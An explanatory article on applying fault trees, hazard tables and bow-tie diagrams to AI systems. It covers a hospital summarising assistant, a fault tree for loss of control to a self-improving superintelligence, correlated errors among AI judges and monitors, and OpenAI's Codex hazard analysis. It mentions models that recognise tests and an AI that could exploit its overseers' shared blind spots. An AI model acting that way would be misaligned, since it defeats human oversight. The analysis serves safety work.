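# Locating Failure Points in AI Systems: Fault Trees, Hazard Analysis and Failure Tracing

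## The parts of an AI system and the ways harm can enter

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering that tries to find out how a system could do harm, either beforehand or from records after something has gone wrong. Several of its methods date from American aerospace and missile programmes of the early 1960s, and the nuclear industry adopted them after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) reports that early in the Apollo project NASA calculated the odds of a successful Moon mission, found them unacceptably low, and did little more analysis of this kind until the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Researchers and AI companies now apply these methods to AI systems, along with others from computer security and from research on language models, which are programs that learn to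 read and write by training on large amounts of text.

### Components, failures, hazards and losses

A component is any part of the system under analysis, including data, software, people, teams and written rules. A loss is an outcome that the people concerned regard as unacceptable, such as a death or a leak of patient records. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss, whether or not any component has failed. Leveson and Thomas (2018) use this definition in their engineering handbook and illustrate the difference between a hazard and a loss with a nuclear plant. Deaths in a nearby town are a loss that depends partly on the wind, which engineers cannot control. They can control the release of radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. Leveson and Thomas do not count conditions that the system needs in order to do its job as hazards. An aircraft in flight can crash,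 for example, but being in flight is not a hazard because an aircraft has to fly to do its job.

A component fails when it does not do what people meant it to do. A safeguard is a component whose task is to prevent, detect or limit harm. An entry point is a component, or a link between components, where a mistake, misuse or a bad objective can enter the system.

Some writers on AI use "hazard" differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) applies it to "any event or activity" that could cause harm, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the source of a risk. Under such a definition, a model's skill at writing malware might be a hazard. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) keeps the engineers' sense, in which the hazard would be a state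 such as "the product gives working attack code to strangers". Two lists of AI hazards may therefore share almost no items simply because they use different definitions.

A system can cause a loss even when none of its parts has failed. Leveson and Thomas describe a day when the car ferries of coastal Washington state stopped running. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off, as every parked car does on a ferry. The devices and the ferries both worked, but nobody could drive the rental cars ashore until enough tow trucks arrived. An analyst who looks only for broken parts will miss this kind of problem. The opposite case, in which a part fails without causing a loss, is more familiar. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe a system with two amplifiers in parallel, in which 90 per cent of an amplifier's failures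 have no effect on the system because the other amplifier keeps working.

### What an AI system consists of

Bengio and colleagues distinguish between a model and a system. In their example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and other software.

Developers first collect, clean and filter training data. A first round of training yields a base model, which developers then refine, partly by using a reward, a score that the model is trained to increase. The score may come from people's ratings of answers or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check. The finished model is a network whose behaviour depends on numerical weights adjusted during training. The system also includes instructions (standing text that describes the model's job), tools that let the model search, open records or run code,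 and filters that block harmful requests or answers. Users make requests, and operators run and monitor the product. The organisation responsible for the system decides how much testing is enough and who may change the instructions.

Data is the part people most easily forget to check. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) gives an example from ordinary software. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a flawed configuration file that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, many of them in hospitals, banks and airlines. Estimates of the damage exceed five billion dollars. In Shaw's paraphrase, the company first explained that it had validated the code in February and had released only data that night.

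Part-by-part risk lists already exist for agents, which are language models that use tools to act over many steps. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) lists poor alignment and poor reliability as risks of the model, and weak authentication and loose access rights as risks of the tools. Such a list is easy to use, but it would have missed the rental cars. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) warns that model behaviour that is harmless in isolation can become a problem in a larger workflow, so the links between components also count as places where harm can enter.

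### Mistakes, misuse and bad objectives

Harm can enter by mistake, through misuse by people, or through a bad objective that the model acquired in training. This division is adapted from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), which groups risks partly by which actor, if any, has bad intent. In misuse, the user instructs the system to do harm against the developer's wishes. In what the paper calls misalignment, the AI system causes harm knowing that the developer did not intend it. In a mistake, no actor has bad intent. For example, an AI agent that runs a power grid overloads a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance.

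These definitions are a little too narrow for hazard analysis. Shah and colleagues mean mistakes that the AI system makes, but a programmer's slip or a doctor's misreading belongs in the same category. Misuse can come from an insider or an outside attacker as well as from a user. "Knowing" is also an awkward criterion to apply to a machine, and Shah and colleagues themselves stretch it to cover a bias that the model has learned as a kind of instinct. It is simpler to ask what objective training has instilled. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways that objective can go wrong. In goal misspecification, the objective that developers specify imperfectly represents the one they intend. In goal misgeneralisation, the model learns a goal that fits its training data and then wrongly applies it in new situations.

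The three headings overlap, as Shah and colleagues say of their own, and they leave things out. Shah and colleagues add a fourth area, structural risks, for harm that arises among many people, organisations and AI systems and that changing any one of them would not have prevented. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, raises a different objection. Safety engineers ask whether a system harms others, and a system may do so precisely by doing what its makers intended. For example, a system requirement for a self-driving car is that it get into the correct lane for a turn. A separate safety requirement is that it not cross a lane boundary if that would make another road user brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared. An assistant that obediently does a harmful job need involve no mistake, no misuse against the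 developer's wishes and no fault of training. The analyst can catch this harm only by treating the organisation that chose the job as one of the components.

### A hospital assistant, part by part

A tool that summarises patient notes is small enough to use as a worked example. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians at the University of California San Diego tried one on recent patient records in a test environment in August and September 2024. The tool, from the medical software company Epic, sent clinical notes to OpenAI's GPT-4 with one fixed prompt. The physicians wrote comments on 147 summaries. Two reviewers sorted the comments and counted 71 instances of praise, 46 of missing information, 27 of trouble with technical limits such as the permitted length of text, 20 of confusing content,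 and 5 of invented or wrong information.

The grid below shows the three ways harm can enter each of five components of such an assistant. The mistakes listed for the model, the instructions and the note selection come from the San Diego study. The other examples are hypothetical, including the use of physicians' ratings as a reward.

| Component | Mistake | Misuse by people | Bad objective from training |
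|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Raters approve summaries without opening the notes | An insider rates up summaries that favour one drug | Ratings favour smooth, short text, so the model learns to please |
| Model | It misstates the severity of a heart condition | A clerk coaxes it into revealing a celebrity's diagnosis | It drops doubtful findings because tidy summaries scored well |
| Instructions | One prompt serves emergency and primary care alike | An insider adds a line that hides a surgeon's complications | A request for brevity gives the habit of dropping findings more room |
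| Note selection | The length limit admits only two notes | Someone plants a command to the model inside a note | Tests with short records never expose the habit |
| Physician | Acts on the summary without reading the chart | Looks up a neighbour's records | Approves thin summaries, and so rewards the habit |

The length limit repeats the ferry problem. The tool could handle 8,192 tokens (the small pieces into which a language model divides text) for the notes and the summary combined, so some notes were left out when others were long. Every part worked as designed, but the result could still be a hazard, with a physician treating a patient from a summary that lacked a relevant fact. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about AI in general, that each AI may operate exactly as trained and still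 lead to hazards. In other cases the model received the note containing the fact but left the fact out of the summary, as happened with one patient who was being assessed for a kidney transplant. The two kinds of omission look the same to the physician but need different repairs.

The heart condition was a narrowed aortic valve. According to the physician's comment, the note said "severe" and the summary said "moderate", but the paper's own discussion seems to reverse the two. In either case a component failed, but no loss followed because nobody was treating patients from these summaries. Many such errors would also cause no harm in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, found invented and missing information in summaries of 100 emergency visits but judged that individual errors had, on average,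 a low potential for harm. A low average can still include serious errors. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a count by Asgari and colleagues of 12,999 sentences annotated by clinicians. Of these sentences, 1.47 per cent contained inventions, and 44 per cent of those inventions could have affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

One comment from San Diego is hard to place in any one column. A summary left out a patient's premenstrual disorder, for which her medication had changed, and the physician wondered whether the model was biased against attending to women's symptoms. The omission is a mistake if it happened by chance, but if training taught the model to pass over such symptoms, it belongs with the bad objectives, at least on Shah and colleagues' broad reading. A single summary is not enough to tell whether the omission was chance or learned.

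The physician is the last safeguard in every row, but a weak one. Kahl and colleagues hold the physician responsible for verifying the summary, yet full verification means reading the notes, which the tool is meant to spare the physician. They add that missing information is harder to detect than invented information.

### Backward and forward, before and after

An analyst can fill in such a grid from either end. Backward reasoning starts from the unwanted event and looks for its immediate causes, then for the causes of those. Stamatelatos and colleagues insist on small steps. If no water comes from a tap, either the tap is blocked or no water is reaching it, and the analyst should identify these causes before considering whether the water company has cut off the supply.

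Suppose a patient with kidney disease receives a drug that damages the kidneys. The immediate causes are that the summary did not mention the disease and the physician did not open the notes, and both were necessary. The summary did not mention the disease either because the relevant note never reached the model, possibly due to the length limit, or because the model left the disease out, possibly due to the prompt or to training. A fault tree is a diagram of this kind of reasoning.

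Forward reasoning starts from a component and traces the possible effects of its behavior. For example, a length limit that admits only two notes would have no effect on a young patient with a sprained ankle but might have serious consequences for the transplant candidate. FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis) applies this reasoning to each component in a list, while STPA (system-theoretic process analysis) first defines the losses and hazards and then examines the instructions that pass between the parts.

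Working backward from a loss finds only the routes to losses that someone has thought to name. Working forward from a component failure can reveal consequences nobody had listed, but an analyst who considers components one at a time will miss combinations, such as an incomplete summary read by a hurried physician. Stamatelatos and colleagues conclude that a complete set of accident sequences generally requires both approaches.

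Whether the analysis comes before or after an event is a separate matter. Before an event, all the branches are open, and the purpose is to change the design while changes are still easy to make. Afterwards, the records rule out most branches, for example by showing whether the note reached the model. Accident investigators reason backward from evidence, and Leveson and Thomas have a separate method for them, CAST, while STPA is for use during development. Investigators can still reach the wrong answer with evidence. Leveson and Thomas describe a university flight simulator whose rudder pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals held up in real aircraft. An investigator could have blamed the pilots or ordered stronger pedals, but the problem was in the software, which left out the slight dip of the nose when an aircraft comes to a stop. Without that cue, the pilots braked longer and harder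 than they needed to.

### Why a trained model is an awkward component

All these methods require the analyst to know, at some point, what a component is supposed to do. For a valve, this is in the data sheet. Shaw separates the need that people have, the requirement that stands in for it, and the specifications of the system and its components, and something can be lost at each step. Nobody wrote a component specification for a trained model. Developers choose the data and the reward, and the model's behavior results from training. Touzet and colleagues describe such models as "grown" and add that developers lack a complete blueprint of their internal logic. This makes "failure" less clearly defined. Unless somebody has specified that a summary must mention a possible transplant, whether leaving it out is a failure is a matter of opinion.

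Somebody could write the specification afterwards. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that safety requirements for machines with learned parts are rarely complete at the outset. It proposes that AI models draft candidate requirements, which are then screened through formal checks, evidence and human review. Shaw's examples suggest a limit to this approach. Operators at one chemical plant used to notice trouble on their rounds through smells and changes in sound, which nobody had thought of as requirements. They lost these cues when the plant moved them into a central control room.

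Hardware parts break at random, at rates that engineers can measure. Khlaaf argues that software fails systematically, from causes that only a change in its design or documentation will remove, and therefore considers fault trees and FMEA unsuitable for AI. Touzet and colleagues adapt both methods to AI. Khlaaf's argument is strong against giving a model a failure rate as if it were a hardware part, but weaker against using these methods to work out what could lead to what, provided that the analyst does not expect them to reveal failures that arise only when working parts interact.

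Taking a system apart also assumes, as Leveson and Thomas put it, that components act the same on their own as they do in the whole. That assumption is less reliable for AI models. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed in testing.

Like the people safety engineers have long had to account for, an AI model comes without a specification. But a vendor can replace a model overnight with one that behaves differently, whereas no hospital replaces its entire medical staff at once. The San Diego tool ran on the March 2023 version of GPT-4. By the time Kahl and colleagues published, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 could take in 400,000 tokens. Switching to it would nearly close the entry point at the length limit but might open another, since they warn that longer inputs can also cause confusion.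 Stamatelatos and colleagues describe a fault tree as a snapshot of one configuration at one time, and the same is true of the grid above. The new model may also be more capable than its safeguards allow for. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* sets a safety constraint that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities, and an upgrade can violate it even if no component fails.

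## A fault tree for losing control of superintelligent AI

Bell Laboratories devised the fault tree in 1962 to assess the safety of a missile launch control system, according to *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA)*, a guide from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) applies the method to something that has never happened, a global catastrophe caused by an artificial superintelligence (an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects). In their scenario, people build a "seed AI" that can improve its own hardware or software. Each version builds a more intelligent successor, a process known as takeoff, until one has a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for enough power to dominate the world completely. The superintelligence uses that power to cause a catastrophe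 such as human extinction.

### AND gates and OR gates

A fault tree has an unwanted event at the top, called the top event, and gates that connect it to its causes below. An event above an AND gate occurs only if all the events directly below the gate occur, while an event above an OR gate needs only one of them. The events at the bottom, which the analyst does not break down further, are called basic events.

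Stamatelatos and colleagues use the example of a pipe to show how the choice of top event changes a fault tree. Water runs from a source through two valves to a receiver. If the top event is that no water arrives, the tree consists of OR gates, because a dry source or a single blocked valve is enough to cause it. If the top event is that water arrives when it should not, the tree consists of AND gates, because the source must supply water and both valves must let it through.

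If the causes are independent, the event above an AND gate has probability p₁ × p₂ × p₃ and so on. The event above an OR gate is avoided only if every cause is absent. Each cause is absent with probability 1 − p, so all of them are absent with probability ∏(1 − p), where ∏ means "multiply these together", and the event has probability 1 − ∏(1 − p). If each of the three faults in the pipe had a 1 per cent chance (an illustrative figure), the receiver would be dry about 3 per cent of the time and would get unwanted water one time in a million.

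Both formulas assume the events are independent. In general, the chance of both A and B is the chance of A times the chance of B given A, and the chance of B given A can be much larger than the chance of B alone.

### Down from the top event

Barrett and Baum's top event is the catastrophe. Directly below it, an AND gate joins two events: a superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, and its actions are unsafe. The first of these is the loss of control. For the purposes of the paper, Barrett and Baum assume that humanity losing control of its own destiny is not in itself a catastrophe, and they acknowledge that others may contest this. A reader who does contest it would make loss of control the top event and drop the branch for unsafe actions. The top event would then have fewer conditions to satisfy, so its probability would be higher.

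Each of the two events has three conditions beneath it, again under AND gates, so all six conditions must hold.

| Condition | What lies beneath it | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff can produce a superintelligence | Nothing further | None |
| People build a seed AI | A novel design, a whole brain emulation or another type | Review boards for risky research |
| Containment fails | Failure to limit takeoff; failure to contain the result | Review boards, human enhancement, confinement, enforcement by other AIs |
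| Human attempts to make its goals safe fail | Failures of theory, implementation and so on | Encouragement of safety research |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | Nothing further | None |
| Nothing deters it from acting unsafely | Nothing further | None |

A long list of necessary conditions is less reassuring if some of them are close to certain. If each of the six had an independent probability of 50 per cent, to take an illustrative figure, the product would be 1.6 per cent. Barrett and Baum cite writers who expect a sufficiently intelligent mind to become altruistic. They also cite the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who argues that almost any simple goal could be unsafe, since even an AI that only wanted to play good chess might hoard the world's resources to play better. Bostrom argues that nobody could deter a superintelligence with a decisive advantage. A reader who agrees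 with both Omohundro and Bostrom would set two of the six probabilities to 1, which raises the product to 6.25 per cent. Stamatelatos and colleagues have a "No Miracles Rule" against counting on an unexpected breakdown to interrupt a chain of faults. Omohundro and the writers who expect altruism disagree about whether an AI that corrects its own goals would be such a miracle.

The seed AI branch is mostly OR gates. A novel design could be an AI with roughly human-level general intelligence, a specialist in coding and AI research that is below human level at most other things, a partial imitation of the brain, or something else. The paper predates today's language models, but one that became good enough at AI research would count as a specialist. Whole brain emulation has an AND gate because it requires scanning a brain, translating the scan into digital form and running a working simulation.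 Blocking any one of these steps would prevent emulation but not the other routes to seed AI.

Barrett and Baum add interventions to the tree using a convention from influence diagrams, where an arrow from a decision to an event means the decision can change the event's probability. They draw a separate arrow from the review boards to each basic event in the seed AI branch, because a board might work well against a large, dedicated brain-imitation project but badly against an AI that emerged from existing networks. A board could also miss secret projects or have no authority abroad. Human enhancement, for example through brain-computer interfaces, has arrows to the events of a slow takeoff, in which enhanced people might keep up with the AI. However, enhanced people could also build an unsafe AI themselves.

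Barrett and Baum describe the gate in the containment branch inconsistently. They write that containment fails if the limits on takeoff fail "or" if people fail to contain the resulting superintelligence, but their next sentence joins the two conditions with "and". Only AND fits their definition, since a superintelligence that remains contained has not gained a decisive advantage. If the two failures were independent and each had a 30 per cent probability, the probability of containment failing would be 9 per cent with an AND gate and 51 per cent with an OR gate.

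Barrett and Baum offer two alternative diagrams of human attempts to give the AI safe goals. One groups the attempts by school of thought under three headings, which are proving safety mathematically before launch, training the AI towards safe goals during takeoff (somewhat as parents raise a child), and everything else. Under each heading, the attempt can fail because nobody makes it, the theory is wrong, the implementation is wrong, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. Each failure can come before or during takeoff, which gives 30 basic events, each with its own arrow from safety research.

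The other drawing starts from specific measures, four of which go into the seed AI before takeoff: safe goals, stable goals, openness to later training, and a catch-all for the rest. Barrett and Baum do not know which gate belongs above them, so they write "AND/OR?". If openness to training would be enough to correct any bad goal later, one successful measure is sufficient and trouble requires all four to fail, which is an AND gate. If safe goals are useless unless they are also stable, every measure is necessary and a single failure causes trouble, which is an OR gate. Suppose each measure had an independent 30 per cent chance of failing. The chance of trouble would be 0.3⁴, or 0.8 per cent, with an AND gate and 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 per cent, with an OR gate. Finding out which gate is correct therefore matters more than refining the 30 per cent figure.

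### Cut sets in a small tree

A cut set is a combination of basic events that can produce the top event. It is minimal if no event in it is superfluous. A reduced version of the model, with only five basic events, is small enough to solve by hand:

catastrophe = (N or W) and C and (T or I)

Here N is a seed AI of novel design, W a whole brain emulation, C a failure of containment, T a flaw in the theory of safe goals and I a flaw in its implementation. Multiplying out the brackets gives four minimal cut sets: {N, C, T}, {N, C, I}, {W, C, T} and {W, C, I}. None of them consists of a single event. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise looking for single-event cut sets first because they are often a system's weak links.

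The same tree also shows how to prevent the catastrophe. C is in every cut set, so reliable containment would be enough. Otherwise people would have to rule out both N and W, or both T and I. Engineers call these combinations minimal path sets. Ruling out N alone would leave two of the four cut sets intact.

Analysts usually estimate the top event's probability by adding up the probabilities of the cut sets. With illustrative values of 0.4 for N, 0.1 for W, 0.5 for C, 0.4 for T and 0.3 for I, the sum is 17.5 per cent. Working through the gates gives the exact answer, 13.3 per cent. The sum is too high because it counts more than once any case in which several cut sets occur together. With inputs a tenth as large, the two methods agree to within 3 per cent, so the shortcut works well for reliable hardware but poorly for events that many people consider quite likely.

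### One cause, two failed safeguards

A common cause is one condition that makes several safeguards fail together. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that leaving out common causes can lead to a significant underestimate of the top event's probability. They mention check valves that workers installed backwards, an error that went unnoticed because nobody tested the valves afterwards. A second valve would not help if the same crew installed it backwards too.

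If two safeguards each fail 10 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of the time. These numbers, too, are illustrative. If a fifth of each safeguard's failures instead come from a shared cause, that cause makes both fail 0.2 × 0.1 = 2 per cent of the time. The remaining failures are independent and coincide (0.8 × 0.1)² = 0.64 per cent of the time. The total is 2.64 per cent, more than two and a half times the rate with full independence. A third safeguard of the same kind would lower the total only to 2.05 per cent, and adding more could never bring it below 2 per cent. With full independence, a third safeguard would cut the rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

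Barrett and Baum's tree has at least one common cause of this kind, though they do not label it as one. A fast takeoff would weaken containment by leaving people no time to intervene, and it would also rule out training the AI towards safe goals along the way. Suppose fast and slow takeoffs are equally likely and that, at either speed, containment and goal safety fail independently, each with a 90 per cent chance in a fast takeoff and a 10 per cent chance in a slow one. Each then fails half the time overall. Multiplying these overall rates gives a 25 per cent chance that both fail, but the correct figure is 41 per cent.

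When the seed AI is built also affects both branches, in opposite directions. Building it earlier might make takeoff slower and easier to contain, but would leave less time to design safe goals. The yes-or-no event "people build a seed AI" doesn't show this trade-off, and CSIRO lists the difficulty of representing time among the drawbacks of fault trees.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

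The question is a practical one, because developers already use language models to grade one another's answers and to monitor products in use. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked 15 models from five families to judge the same true and false claims. They were interested in false agreement, where two models accept the same false claim. Its rate depends on the models' individual error rates, p₁ and p₂, and on the correlation between their errors, ρ:

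false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

When ρ is zero, this is the ordinary AND gate. For the models' written answers, Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.25, after correcting for a tendency to answer yes. If two checkers with that correlation each missed 10 per cent of false claims, they would both miss 3.25 per cent of them, compared with 1 per cent if ρ were zero. In the study's worst case, 37 per cent of the claims that both models accepted were false.

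Choosing a checker from another model family may do little to reduce false agreement. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgements from their internal activity instead of their text, the correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but false agreement fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With a different way of reading the activity, it rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. A checker from another family may be less accurate, and its extra errors can cancel the benefit of its independence.

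Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to catch some shared errors without an answer key. They gave both models a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." If both models accept both statements, they share an error, whichever statement is true. But if both accept the false statement and reject the true one, the test misses the error because their answers are consistent. A model trained to be more consistent could therefore pass the test more often without making fewer mistakes.

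Better models may make the problem worse. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. A model acting as a judge will then tend to overrate weaker models, because it marks the mistakes it shares with them as correct.

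A larger panel doesn't help much either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so Kohli calculated that the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions about Colombian law, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent.

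When there are three or more safeguards, their error rates and pairwise correlations do not determine how often they all fail at once, as Chen (2026) proved for groups of models in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*. In a test of 67 models on mathematics problems, all of them failed on 17 of the 330 problems (5.2 per cent), although the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 per cent. The count is small, and a few errors in the answer key would produce the same pattern. Still, an analyst who places several AI checkers under an AND gate should count their joint failures directly.

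These results bear on enforcement, one of Barrett and Baum's interventions, in which some AIs stop another from gaining a decisive advantage. Its value depends on the enforcers not sharing the other AI's faults. However, the experiments measured ordinary mistakes on fixed questions. An AI trying to get past its overseers could do worse damage by seeking out the errors they have in common.

### Bow-tie diagrams

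A fault tree ends at its top event. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains that an event tree starts from an event and works forward, branching on whether each safeguard succeeds or fails. A bow-tie diagram combines the two. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026) describes a layout with the unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Safeguards on the left are meant to prevent the event, and those on the right are meant to limit the damage. The diagram can also include escalation factors, which are conditions that weaken or defeat a safeguard.

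*The Perils of Agency* (2026) asked developers of AI agents to draw bow-tie diagrams of their own products. Each developer placed at the centre a risk they had tried to reduce, then added its causes, its consequences and the controls they had used. The study also asked about the difficulties and trade-offs of the preventive controls, so it covers the organisation as well as the software.

Suppose such a developer chose "the agent deletes a customer's files". A vague request might be one cause, with a confirmation step as the safeguard. Lost work would be a consequence, with backups as the safeguard. If the agent's account can both skip the confirmation and erase the backups, one excessive permission defeats both safeguards. A bow-tie makes this easy to overlook because it draws the two safeguards far apart, so the analyst has to look for escalation factors that appear on both sides.

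Barrett and Baum's model fits awkwardly into a bow-tie diagram. If the middle event is the AI gaining a decisive strategic advantage, the right-hand side should hold recovery measures, but they assume that people would have no hope of fixing the AI's goals once takeoff was over. Apart from deterrence, any protection on the right must be in place before the middle event. For a superintelligence, then, most of the useful work is in preventing that event, on the left-hand side.

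### A tree without numbers

Barrett and Baum give no probability of catastrophe. They say that many of the values are highly uncertain and that quantifying them rigorously would take significant further research. Nobody can test a thousand seed AIs the way an engineer can test a thousand valves, so numbers for this tree would have to come largely from expert judgement. A computer simulation would not change that. If a program draws every input at random from an expert's range, the result can look precise because the program assumes the draws are independent, and high and low values then tend to offset one another.

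The objection about missing branches is more serious. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) calls it intractable to list every possible harm from AI systems, and Stamatelatos and colleagues say that even an ordinary fault tree includes only the faults that the analyst considers realistic. A cause missing from an OR gate makes the estimate too low, and a condition missing from an AND gate makes it too high. Barrett and Baum add an "other" event in many places, which keeps the logic complete but gives analysts nothing to measure. They also leave out every catastrophe that does not involve a self-improving AI. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats gradual loss of control as a separate risk, which would need its own tree. Harmful interactions between parts that all work correctly are another gap.

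Barrett and Baum reply that all models are wrong, but that theirs can still help people see where the main uncertainties lie, which early events to watch for and where to intervene. Chin likewise maps pathways without probabilities to find points for intervention. Meta has said that it maps the causal pathways to catastrophic outcomes, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) suggests that the company could set out the steps more precisely with fault trees or event trees. This could also help with oversight, because outsiders could look for a missing step or a doubtful gate even without figures to check.

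Touzet and colleagues do not think this is enough, because scenarios without estimates cannot support decisions about trade-offs. They are right about decisions such as how to divide a budget between review boards and safety research, since the tree has an arrow for each but doesn't show how strong its effect is. Estimates for misuse can draw on more evidence, including attacks with today's models. For superintelligence, though, the "AND/OR?" gates must be settled first. While experts cannot agree whether one successful safety measure would be enough or all of them are necessary, any single probability for the top event mostly reflects which gate the analyst chose.

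## OpenAI's hazard table for the Codex programming model

Unlike a fault tree, a hazard table starts from a product, lists many ways it could do harm, and rates each harm by severity and likelihood. In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) describe one they built at OpenAI for Codex, a GPT language model trained further on public code from GitHub. Programmers could use Codex through GitHub's Copilot assistant or through an API, which let other software send requests to the model. The analysis is now a historical document, and one of its ratings depended on a weakness that coding models no longer have.

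### Capabilities before hazards

Khlaaf and colleagues tested what Codex could do before they listed its hazards, which they admit may seem counter-intuitive. They did so because an ordinary risk assessment relies, often implicitly, on knowing what a system can do and how it fails, and in 2022 nobody yet knew this about language models that write code.

The tests varied how abstract a request was and how much reasoning the program needed. Codex could handle relations among two or three variables but struggled with four or more. It never produced a correct program that required several processes to run at once and coordinate. It did best on problems that fit into a single function or module, and it could not handle system-level descriptions, such as the requirements for an aircraft. The results were also unstable, since the code's correctness often depended on a single word in the request.

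After getting these results, the team looked for hazards from six sources: applications of the model; alignment (how far its behaviour matches what users intend); system design and implementation; regulatory and legal oversight; defence and security; and economic and environmental impacts. The hazards they found include three that Codex could contribute to while working as intended: programmers trusting the model so much that they stop checking its work, breaches of export-control law and the loss of programming jobs.

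### Severity, probability and four decisions

The analyst gives each hazard a severity class from 1 to 4 and a probability level from A to E. Khlaaf and colleagues based the probability levels on a US Department of Defense standard, but they found the usual severity classes too narrow for language models and wrote their own. Class 1 includes death and permanent total disability. Class 2 includes serious errors that affect many people, class 3 includes similar errors that affect a few, and class 4 is for harm with no long-term effects. The number and letter form an index, such as 2B, and each index corresponds to one of four decisions.

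| Severity | A: frequent | B: probable | C: occasional | D: remote | E: improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: catastrophic | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review |
| 2: critical | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review |
| 3: major | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review |
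| 4: minor | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

If a hazard is rated "unacceptable", the company must stop operations and fix the problem immediately. If it is rated "undesirable", upper management decides whether to accept it. Hazards in the next band need only a management review, and those in the last band need no review.

Analysts often calculate such an index by multiplying probability by severity. Khlaaf and colleagues did not always have the data for that, and looking up the pair in a grid also avoids arithmetic on ranked scores, where a 4 need not mean twice as much as a 2. A class 1 (catastrophic) hazard is acceptable only if it is improbable, and two steps up in probability, from E to C, are enough to halt operations. The definition of "direct harm" fits this scheme badly. Direct harm belongs to class 1, but the paper defines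 it broadly enough to cover abusive text that makes someone suffer, so a literal reading of the grid would give frequent insults the same rating as frequent deaths.

### Copied bugs and weapons software

If a programmer asks Copilot to improve a program that already contains a subtle bug, Codex might continue in the same style and add more defects, which could compromise the security and privacy of the program's users. Khlaaf and colleagues rated this hazard 2B, which is unacceptable. They proposed tools that scan code for flaws, training to block malicious suggestions, and documentation of the model's limits. They judged that these controls would lower the probability from B to C. The severity stays at 2, which makes sense because a flaw that gets past the controls does as much damage as before. The resulting rating of 2C is undesirable.

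Changing one letter, which is a matter of judgement, therefore turns an order to stop into a choice for upper management. Khlaaf and colleagues say the size of each control's effect is an open question and propose to check it through human evaluation and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system misbehave.

The other row concerns help with building safety-critical systems, including weapons. A hostile state or political group enters a high-level description of an aerospace or weapons system, and Codex writes some of the software. People could die, so the severity is 1. The probability is E because Codex could not yet write code beyond "tightly specified, constrained problem instances or narrow tasks".

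For this hazard, Khlaaf and colleagues proposed limiting how many requests a user could send and restricting the model's use of nested and helper functions, which are small pieces of code that serve a larger program. Codex had sometimes written simple helper functions, and they thought this might be an early sign that it could one day build whole systems. With both controls, the rating moves from 1E to 3E. Both ratings are acceptable with management review, so the controls don't change the decision.

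Khlaaf and colleagues explain the probability rating of E but not the drop in severity from 1 to 3. A limit on requests might make a weapon slower to build, which would be a reason to lower the probability, but it would not make the finished weapon less deadly. The change in severity hardly mattered in 2022, because 1E, 2E and 3E all lead to the same decision.

### How the 1E rating expired

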